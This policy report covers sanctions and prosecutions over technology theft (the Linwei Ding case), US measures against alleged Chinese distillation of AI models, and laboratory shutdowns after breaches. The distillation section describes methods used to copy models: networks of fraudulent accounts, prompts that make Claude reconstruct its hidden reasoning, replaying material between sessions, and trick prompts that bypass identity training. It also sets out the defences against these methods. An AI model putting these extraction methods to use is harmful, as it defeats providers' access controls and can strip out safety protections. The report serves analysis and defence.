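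In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The charges concerned files he copied between May 2022 and April 2023, but he did not apply to a Chinese government talent programme until later in 2023. By then, according to the judge, the evidence suggested at most an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

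On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison. The judge called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and rejected the defence's request for three months at home, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution.

The theft counts allowed up to 10 years each, but the standard range in Ding's case was zero to six months (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Federal guidelines for these crimes depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, so the low range suggests that the court didn't attribute a large loss to the theft. That would help explain why Williams, who admitted to a $35 million loss, got a sentence seven times as long. In another trade-secrets case, an engineer named Gong got nearly four years. He had sought Chinese talent-programme money for electronics that he said could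 help guide missiles.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, so both the conviction and the acquittals could still be overturned.

Until October 2026, only Ding had been punished. On 19 October the State Department used the 2023 Act for the second time, and for the first time against Chinese companies. It sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus-linked entities, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Act covers only theft on or after 5 January 2023, and Ding made most of his uploads before then.

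OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, lists five measures against the MiraclePlus funds:

- The United States froze their property and banned most transactions with them, except imports of goods.
- American banks may not lend any of them more than $10 million in a year.
- Foreign exchange transactions within US jurisdiction are off limits.
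- So are bank transfers within US jurisdiction.
- Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

Operation Zero had faced the same five sanctions. The government could have used the Entity List in either case, but export controls would have little effect on a venture fund that buys no advanced equipment. Other parties have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain dealings with the sanctioned entities (EconoTimes, *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft*, 2026).

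Ding's lawyers had already described Zhisuan as defunct, so the sanctions probably hurt MiraclePlus more. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denies having invested and complains that it got no warning (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). The firm has backed some of China's most promising technology start-ups and is trying to get the sanctions lifted. If the sanctions last, other investors will have a stronger reason to ask where a founder got his technology.

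The sanctions named no Chinese agency. The judge had found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, so Washington was not necessarily shielding Beijing. The Chinese commerce ministry nevertheless promised "necessary measures". A week later it published draft rules that would let it restrict the investment, trade and travel of foreign companies that steal Chinese trade secrets and threaten China's national interests.

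Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) points out that the Chinese draft would allow action over a potential threat, before any harm occurs. Beijing had been tightening its control over technology exports all year, so it had probably been working on the rules before the American announcement. Still, the draft would give it a ready way to retaliate.

### Which thefts lead to sanctions

| Case | Sanctions | Official public blame | American leverage | Competing American aim |
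|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Pakistan | Aid cut in 1979 | Yes | Aid | Afghanistan, from December 1979 |
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg | Import bans in 1988 | Yes | US market | Good relations with allies |
| Fujian Jinhua | Entity List in 2018 | Yes | Chipmaking machines | Little, during a trade war |
| Personnel records | None | Not at the time | Banks, US market | Agreement on commercial hacking |
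| SolarWinds | 2021 | Yes | Banks | Stable relations with Russia |
| Operation Zero | 2026 | Yes | Banks | Talks over Ukraine |
| Zhisuan and MiraclePlus | 2026 | Yes | Banks, investors | Trade with China |

Every sanctioned case in the table involved public blame, partly because a government can't openly sanction a company without saying what it did. But blame doesn't always lead to sanctions. In July 2021, three months after the SolarWinds measures, the United States and its allies blamed China's Ministry of State Security for an attack on Microsoft's email servers. The Justice Department announced charges against four Chinese nationals over other hacking, but the administration imposed no sanctions over the email attack.

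The same president was in office, both operations had affected thousands of organisations, and both accusations were public. One possible reason for the difference is that the United States traded far more with China than with Russia and would have lost more in a wider conflict. Another is that European allies were willing to join the accusation but not necessarily the sanctions.

Dependence on American supplies seems to have more effect on how much a sanction hurts than on whether the US government imposes it. Jinhua needed American machines and stopped production almost at once. Russia's intelligence service needed very little from America. The government still sanctioned companies that supported it, but sanctions on a target with so little to lose are mostly a way to express disapproval.

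Governments can withhold sanctions or lift them early when they conflict with other aims, as happened with Pakistan. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had shelved plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over the telephone intrusions, because it didn't want to disrupt a trade truce with China. Less than a year later it sanctioned MiraclePlus, a start-up investor. MiraclePlus is a much smaller target than a government ministry, so the administration may have judged that it could punish the firm without endangering the truce.

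These patterns come from a few well-known cases, and only one row of the table has no sanctions. The true share of thefts without sanctions is certainly higher. For instance, no publicly known US sanctions followed the 2009 intrusion into Google or the 2023 theft of Microsoft's signing key.

### How often governments respond, and whether it deters anyone

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, keeps a list of suspected state-sponsored cyber operations dating back to 2005. It records whether the victim's government responded publicly, for example with a denunciation, criminal charges or sanctions. Most entries show no known response. The list includes only operations that became public and doesn't separate the theft of strategic technology from other spying, so it can't reliably show how often governments respond publicly to such theft.

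A 2021 count by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that most people and organisations under US cyber sanctions were connected to Russia or Iran, and few to China. American officials complained more about Chinese than Iranian theft of technology, so the number of sanctions against each country doesn't simply reflect how much was stolen. The European Union has used cyber sanctions more sparingly. It created them in 2019, first used them in July 2020 and had listed only about 20 people and organisations by early 2025.

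It is harder to establish whether sanctions deter anyone, because nobody can count the thefts that didn't happen. The best-known general study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of 204 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition and accepted fewer than 5% of its cases as successes, mainly because he thought force or other causes explained many of the other reported successes. Both studied whether sanctions change a government's policy after it has acted, not whether the threat of sanctions prevents theft.

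Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that laws such as the Symington Amendment made the American threat of sanctions credible from the late 1970s. Countries that depended on the United States had a lot to lose, so most decided not to start nuclear weapons programmes. The countries that went ahead had less to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed therefore makes the policy look like a failure, because it leaves out the countries that the threat deterred.

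The same could be true of technology theft. Companies that need American chips or investors might avoid stolen secrets because they have seen what happened to Jinhua. Intelligence services are less likely to be deterred, since they have little American business to lose. Deterrence also requires a credible threat, and the threat is weak when an Act goes unused for three years.

Prosecutions have a similar weakness. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Ding's lawyers argued that the publicity and the end of his career were enough to deter others, but the judge thought deterrence required prison. Neither would do much to deter a hacker in China who never travels to a country that might arrest him. Su Bin, who helped steal the C-17 and fighter data, went to prison because he was in Canada. His two partners stayed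 in China, and no American court has tried them.

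## The US response to Chinese copying of AI models by distillation

American AI companies accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models by distillation, and the US government has supported the accusation. Since April 2026 it has responded with a memorandum, diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions and a public warning that named six companies. It has also restricted Chinese AI companies for other stated reasons. But as of early December 2026, it was not publicly known to have sanctioned any company for distillation.

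### How distillation works at scale

A developer can make a cheaper version of its own large model by having it write many answers and training a small model on them. Someone who wants to copy a competitor's model does much the same, but first has to get access to it.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers get around this through services that resell access from large pools of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic closed, and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

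Reselling is profitable in itself. Lawfare describes resellers that collect free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several customers and sometimes secretly substitute a cheaper model. They also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers, who can train on an American model's answers without prompting it themselves.

The copier trains its own model (the student) on prompts and the stronger model's answers, adjusting the student's weights to raise the probability it assigns to each token of those answers. For each answer, training reduces −Σ log *p*(*yₜ*), where *p*(*yₜ*) is the probability the student assigns to the *t*-th token, given everything before it. A token assigned a 10% probability adds about 2.3 to the total, while one assigned 90% adds about 0.1. Training therefore changes the student most where it assigns a low probability to the stronger model's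 tokens.

A developer distilling its own model can also use the probabilities that the large model assigned to all the tokens it didn't output. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, so the student model learns less from each answer.

A developer can also use the stronger model to grade answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude do this using a marking scheme. The developer can then reward its own model for answers that get high marks, so the model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the stronger model's wording.

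The most valuable text to copy is a model's step-by-step reasoning. American developers hide some or all of it, so copiers look for ways to extract it. DeepSeek allegedly gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it.

### What a copier gets

A distiller gets only an imitation of the model, unlike someone who steals the weights. The imitation is likely to be best at the kinds of task the distiller asked about. The distiller also needs a capable model of its own to train.

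The difference roughly matches two stages of training. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and takes huge amounts of computing power, and post-training improves how it handles particular tasks. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, who expects measures against distillation to affect mainly post-training. Developers still have to do their own pretraining.

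A distiller also has to come back whenever a better model appears. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was copying an older one, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Because distillers need continued access, the victim has a chance to interrupt the copying, but it has no such chance once a thief has the weights.

Distillation may not copy a model's safeguards. If a model is trained only on Claude's useful answers, its training data has no examples of Claude refusing to help with a weapon, and Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep such protections. If the copier then publishes the weights, anyone can use the copied model.

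### The allegations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it published larger figures and accused seven Chinese developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
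|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

The other two were Xiaomi and SenseTime. These numbers don't show how fast the copying grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at finding it. Its June estimate for Alibaba had been 28 million exchanges, as *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much any of these companies' models improved.

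Anthropic says it has high confidence about which companies were behind the February campaigns. It compared internet addresses, payment methods and the technical details attached to requests. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this because the evidence is in Anthropic's own records.

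Anthropic said that, beyond training, Moonshot had secretly passed about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and shown the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Some exchanges in the campaigns contained sensitive information from individuals and multinational companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

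Other American companies made similar complaints. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used third-party services to hide their access. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI publicly sided with the American companies in a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

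The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offered this as an inference and presented no direct evidence that Beijing had organised the copying.

The release dates of some models limit how much the alleged copying could have helped. The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its R1 and V3 models and listed GPT-5 among the models it copied. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 in June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot released K3, so Fable 5's answers probably affected only the last stage of K3's training.

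### Denials and doubts

China's Commerce Ministry rejects the accusation. It also argues that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the translation and summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

Some Chinese research supports the American account. The Jamestown Foundation describes a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who used trick prompts to bypass models' training about their own identity. The responses identified Alibaba's Qwen-Max as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 as a model created by OpenAI. These responses suggest distillation but don't prove it, because a model can also learn such statements from chatbot conversations posted online. They also don't show whether any copying broke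 a provider's terms.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed that the government found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. The reported finding would be stronger evidence if outsiders could examine the tests.

Distillation may not explain most of China's progress. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't think it could explain away K3's performance. His doubt carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the accusers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks people overstate the effect of distillation and it is becoming less important as training methods change. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports both views and largely shares them. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American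 ones.

Anthropic claims only that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The developers could also be good engineers, and outsiders cannot easily measure how much of K3's performance came from their own work and how much from American models.

### The memorandum and the threat

The White House acted two months after Anthropic's February disclosure. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who heads its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies National Science and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models and called the practice unacceptable because it undermined American research.

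Kratsios committed the administration to four things:

- It would share information about the campaigns with American AI companies.
- It would help the companies coordinate their defences.
- It would work with them on best practices for detecting and stopping distillation.
- It would "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible to account.

Only the fourth step could lead to punishment, and it was a promise to consider options. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) compared these steps to the ineffective measures Washington used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

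The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing. Its instructions named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander".

Members of Congress have also proposed legislation, but the administration's measures up to early December all relied on powers it already had. Existing law is hard to apply to distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that it is unclear whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets, which matters for sanctions under the 2023 Act that the government used in response to Linwei Ding's theft from Google. In May 2025, one expert recommended that Congress criminalize intentional distillation that violates a provider's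 terms.

In June, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that in 2025 a committee of officials had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had not carried out the decision.

The known case against DeepSeek was about its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services. Distillation was not the public reason for the listings, which the committee approved before Anthropic's February disclosure. Distillation may still have influenced officials, since they already suspected DeepSeek of it by January 2025.

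The most direct threat came in July, soon after Moonshot released K3. Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to copy American models secretly and on a large scale. Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". Uren thought at the time that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported on 27 July that Beijing had told Washington to stop politicising technology and trade.

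The September advisory came next but contained only accusations and advice for American developers. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), there had still been no Entity List action over distillation by 15 October.

### The DeepSeek order and the chip rules

On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order that excludes DeepSeek's products from all federal civilian computer systems and purchases. It extended a similar December 2025 order for the intelligence agencies. Companies that sell to the government must also keep DeepSeek, including AI tools built on its open-source code, out of their operations.

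The department cited data and supply-chain risks, arguing that DeepSeek might send sensitive information about government employees to servers in China, where the authorities could legally demand it. This argument is weaker for tools built on DeepSeek's open models, since a company can run those on its own computers without sending anything to China. Still, the stated purpose was to protect the government's data, not American AI companies' models.

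The order may also hurt DeepSeek commercially. Steptoe expects it to discourage companies that want government work from using DeepSeek's cheaper models for any purpose. Beijing treated the order as a disguised export control.

A Commerce Department rule covering computing power outside China took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. Under the new rule, certain data centres need a licence to provide large amounts of this computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China. In guidance on 1 December, the department said that some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The department will decide applications case by case.

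The controls also require licences to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

On 23 November the department added Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions to the Entity List, along with Megaspeed, a data-centre company, and several of its affiliates. The department was concerned that advanced AI chips were being diverted to China. Alibaba told Bloomberg that the listing was "erroneous" because Apex had never diverted restricted chips (The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*).

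Chip diversion explains the listing much better than copying does, even though Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had ever seen. The department listed a subsidiary that rented or bought computing, and another company that nobody had accused of distillation.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | NSTM-4 | Distillation |
| Reported in June | Entity List additions approved but held back | National security, including alleged military support by DeepSeek |
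| July | Treasury's threat of sanctions | Distillation |
| 8 September | Advisory from three agencies | Distillation |
| 20 October | Exclusion of DeepSeek from federal systems | Data and supply-chain risk |
| 19 November | Licences for overseas computing | Chinese access to advanced chips abroad |
| 23 November | Entity List additions | Diversion of chips |

The measures that the government openly tied to distillation imposed no legal penalties. The government gave other official reasons for every measure with legal force, including the October sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, which concerned the files that Ding copied from Google.

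### What held sanctions back

The best evidence about the delay comes from the Entity List decision. Reuters' sources said the administration held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing. For most of the year, it had important meetings with China that new tensions could disrupt. NSTM-4 appeared about three weeks before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* noted that the accusation could complicate the trip. The two presidents met again in September, and their governments then announced a channel for AI talks. They planned further meetings around summits in November and December, and had extended their trade truce to January 2027.

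China can also retaliate with damaging export restrictions. It has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need.

But diplomacy can't be the whole explanation, because the administration adopted the overseas computing rule and listed an Alibaba subsidiary while the truce was in force. A chip rule may be easier to defend in negotiations than a sanction on Moonshot, because it continues an established policy and doesn't require the government to prove who copied what. Washington can also restrict American chips directly, but it can't take back a Chinese model once people have downloaded the weights.

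Measures against Chinese models would also hurt some American companies. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands they needed to read. It instead ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Uren cites this case as a reason not to ban foreign open models outright.

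### The argument for escalating in stages

Just Security argues that American companies can't stop distillation alone, because a developer that succeeds gains a lot and faces almost no penalty. It proposes three stages:

1. The Commerce Department adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List.
2. The president declares a national emergency over the copying of American AI. The government then bars American cloud companies from providing training power to the three developers, and sanctions individual staff and the resellers that run the fraudulent accounts.
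3. If the copying continues, the government freezes the developers' assets and threatens foreign companies that supply them.

At each stage, the government would tell the company how it could get the pressure reduced, such as by dismantling its fraudulent accounts. The aim is to change behaviour, which a government can't do if it uses its harshest penalty first. The first stage should be legally easy because an Entity List decision requires little proof.

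The proposal's weakest point is checking whether a company has stopped copying. A developer could promise to close its accounts, then buy conversation records from resellers. American companies might see fewer suspicious requests, but that could mean the copying had ended or had become harder to detect.

Z.AI's experience also raises doubts about the first stage. The United States put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Z.AI kept releasing competitive models, and Anthropic says the company was copying Claude in the summer of 2026. Just Security concedes that listed companies can use chips in other countries or create new subsidiaries within weeks.

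Some doubt that any penalty would stop the copying. Uren thinks AI is so valuable that Chinese developers will do all they can to overcome American countermeasures. According to Lawfare, efforts to disrupt the resellers will probably have a limited effect because the market is sophisticated and profitable. Uren would rather tighten controls on chips, which he considers the government's most effective tool.

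The US response also faces a charge of hypocrisy, because American developers trained on text from websites, sometimes without permission. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February disclosure by accusing the company of stealing training data on a massive scale. Just Security argues that the cases differ because the Chinese campaigns used fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, and because copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts. That answers the legal comparison fairly well, but Beijing can still easily answer US complaints by pointing to the hypocrisy charge.

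The November rule already resembles the second stage in restricting rented computing, which an ordinary Entity List designation doesn't cover. But it applies to companies based in China whether or not they copied anything, so a developer can't expect to escape it by stopping distillation. The rule therefore gives Washington little of the bargaining power that Just Security wanted. The sceptics' preferred tool is probably better at slowing Chinese developers, while targeted sanctions would give them a clearer reason to stop copying. It is too early to judge the effects of either.

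Chip controls and defences against distillation also depend on each other. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that wider distillation could undercut chip controls, because developers can build abilities by drawing on American models. A developer with fewer chips can also do less with the answers it collects from those models.

### How the companies defend themselves

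A single request for expert data analysis looks harmless, so the main defence is to look for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic built software to detect these patterns, as well as attempts to extract a model's reasoning. It also checks users more strictly in its education, research and start-up programmes, which people often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. It shares technical clues with competitors and cloud companies.

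The accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba all used the same instruction to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which let Anthropic attribute more than 3,500 accounts to a single campaign. A copier could make detection harder by varying its instructions.

More recent defences try to make the answers less useful to distillers. In October Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which limits users' ability to change earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of getting around its protections by replaying material between sessions. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its models. These changes address particular tricks for obtaining reasoning, but a distiller can still train on ordinary answers.

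The three agencies also made a more controversial recommendation, that developers give suspected distillers worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning, without telling them. If told, a copier could switch accounts instead of collecting answers that might spoil its training data. But the developer has to identify copiers correctly, and a large customer or a researcher running thousands of tests can look much like a distiller. The agencies wanted developers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a developer can do this only if it knows who they are.

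### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

In late November Reuters reported that the defences had begun to slow Chinese developers. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one unnamed person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the new computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

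The rule is unlikely to explain much of the delay up to that point, since it took effect only on 19 November and some existing suppliers have until February to get permission. A general shortage of computing power may explain more. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reported that Z.AI had already asked chip suppliers for help in February. GLM-5.5 also needs much more computing power than the company's existing 750-billion-parameter model, because it has about 3 trillion parameters.

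Chan's account of the two stages also doesn't fully fit Z.AI. He expects measures against distillation to slow smaller updates first and computing limits to slow flagships. But Z.AI released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, while safeguards had reportedly delayed its flagship. Chan could still be right, because a flagship needs post-training too, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful about an explanation that depends on one unnamed source.

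People familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. They were forecasting a delay, and the cause they gave was chips.

The gap between American and Chinese models may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and suggests the gap could reach nine months. It mentions distillation defences, chip restrictions and rapid progress by American developers as causes. One index used in such comparisons had also recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' scores.

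Differences between the Chinese developers may eventually help separate the effects of the computing rule from those of better defences against distillation. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. If the computing rule has the larger effect, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down most. Better defences against distillation should affect all four developers, if all four depended on copying.

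## When a breach stops or speeds up the programme it hit

A breach can change the pace of the victim's own work as well as its security. Work stopped in several famous cases, but most of them were not thefts, so they give limited support to the expectation that an AI company would slow down after a serious theft. The best precedent for speeding up is the hydrogen bomb programme after Klaus Fuchs's espionage, which did involve a theft, but historians disagree about how much the theft mattered.

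Managers have two main reasons to stop work after a breach. First, it may be unclear what is missing, and a laboratory can't easily count its disks or samples while scientists keep moving them. Second, continuing may be dangerous, for example if an experiment could release a virus.

Neither reason applies when a foreign state has copied a known set of plans, and stopping would only give that state time to catch up. Officials who believe a rival has gained from a breach therefore have a reason to speed up, even if they're wrong about how much it gained.

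| Stop | Was it a theft? | Who ordered it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2004 | No, the missing disks never existed | Laboratory director | Nearly all work at first | About a month for most activities, 10 months in all |
| US Army biodefence laboratory, 2009 | No, though the FBI blamed an earlier insider theft for the 2001 anthrax letters | Laboratory commander | Most research on dangerous germs and toxins | 16 weeks |
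| Microsoft, 2002 | No, worms had attacked its customers | Company management | New Windows code | About two months |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | No, laboratory accidents | White House and health department | Federal funding for certain virus experiments | 3 years 2 months |

### Los Alamos and the disks that never existed

On 7 July 2004 staff at Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work with classified disks on 15 July and nearly everything else the next day. CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed* reports that the shutdown idled about 12,000 workers.

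Managers had ordered a smaller stop only months earlier. In late 2003 they halted the laboratory's Nuclear Nonproliferation Division because they could not account for ten disks in an inventory, according to Associated Press (2004).

The fullest account of the 2004 shutdown is GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities according to how much harm an accident or security breach could do, and restarted the safest first:

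- The 341 low-risk activities, such as office work and unclassified computing, all had permission to resume by 18 August.
- The 25 moderate-risk activities, such as light laboratory work, all had permission by mid-December.
- Of the 18 high-risk activities, which included work with nuclear materials and classified disks, 78% had permission by early February 2005.

The shutdown officially ended on 27 May 2005. Some work never stopped, because managers exempted anything critical to the laboratory's mission or needed to keep the site safe. Explosive tests for nuclear weapons programmes continued under special supervision.

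Restarting low-risk work took little more than some training and a meeting between each employee and a supervisor. For riskier work, staff had to assess their own operations and satisfy a review board, then get approval from the director and the government's site manager. The deputy energy secretary had to approve any work with classified disks. Staff found 430 problems that they had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait.

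By mid-August, there were already unconfirmed reports that the disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos halts work in wake of apparent security breach* (2004). The Energy Department and the FBI later reached the same conclusion. Someone had entered bar codes for two disks that were never made, and employees then falsified inventory records to hide the mistake.

Fear of a theft can explain why the shutdown began, but not why it lasted nine months after those first reports. The laboratory's managers said they were worried about a wider decline. Los Alamos had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in the 2002 fiscal year. The managers also said the missing disks differed from earlier cases because employees had ignored procedures and tried to hide the loss.

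The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, while its overseer, the NNSA, estimated $370 million. GAO explains the difference with an imaginary unit that spends $10,000 a day on labour, 40% of it on low-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, the laboratory counted only the remaining $6,000 a day as a cost of the shutdown. The NNSA kept counting the full $10,000 until all of the unit's activities had resumed.

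The NNSA called its own figure an upper bound. The laboratory's figure was too low, partly because it left out most of the cost of supporting the stopped work. Including that cost would have raised the figure to about $155 million. Nobody can now work out the true cost because the laboratory did not record how many hours its employees spent on the shutdown.

The government also penalised the laboratory's manager, the University of California, for its mistakes by cutting its fee from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million, the largest such cut ever for a national laboratory.

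The delay to weapons work was modest. The refurbishment of the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, moved from design to production three months late. Only one major delivery date in the laboratory's nuclear weapons programme changed, and managers said almost all programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005. The managers had an interest in saying so, but a senior Navy official also expected the W76 to arrive on time. But the programmes had used up some of the slack in their schedules, so an unexpected test result would have been harder to handle.

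The shutdown also made future losses easier to notice. The laboratory cut its stock of classified disks and similar items from about 35,000 to 20,000 and moved them into 20 central libraries.

Two years later a contract employee really did take classified information from Los Alamos, as GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) records, but that doesn't appear to have led to a comparable shutdown. One likely reason is that investigators could start from recovered documents, whereas in 2004 they were looking for disks that weren't there.

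### Counting germs at Fort Detrick

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and sickened 17. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. It said he used anthrax stolen from a flask there, according to a ScienceInsider report reposted by emptywheel (2009). Ivins killed himself in July 2008 after learning that prosecutors would charge him. His lawyer said he was innocent, and no court tested the evidence.

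The first suspensions came in August 2008, after the FBI named Ivins, when the Navy and the Air Force stopped work in their own biodefence laboratories to review safety procedures (CIDRAP's *Anthrax probe prompts concerns about military labs* (2008)). These may be the closest any case here comes to a pause caused by a theft, but the alleged theft had happened about seven years earlier at a different laboratory.

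The Army tightened security at its five biological and chemical research centres that December. In January 2009 a spot check at Fort Detrick found 20 samples of a dangerous virus in a box that should have held 16. On 4 February the laboratory's commander, Colonel John Skvorak, ordered a complete count.

Until then, the laboratory had checked that it could find every item in its database. The Army also wanted every sample in a freezer matched to a database entry (Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*). The old check could not reveal the theft of an unlisted vial, because nobody knew the vial was there.

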